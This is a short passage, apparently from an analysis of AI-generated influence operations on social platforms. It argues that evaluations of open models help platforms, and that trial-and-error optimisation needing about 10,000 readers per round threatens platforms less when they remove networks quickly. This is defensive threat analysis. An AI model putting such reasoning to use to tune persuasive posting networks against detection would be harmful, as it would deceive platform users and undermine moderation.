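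Evaluations of open models would still be useful to platforms, which have to deal with the accounts whichever model wrote the posts. Suppose a model needs 10,000 readers per round to improve noticeably. Trial and error would then be less of a threat to a platform that usually removes networks before they reach that many people than to one that takes months to find them.
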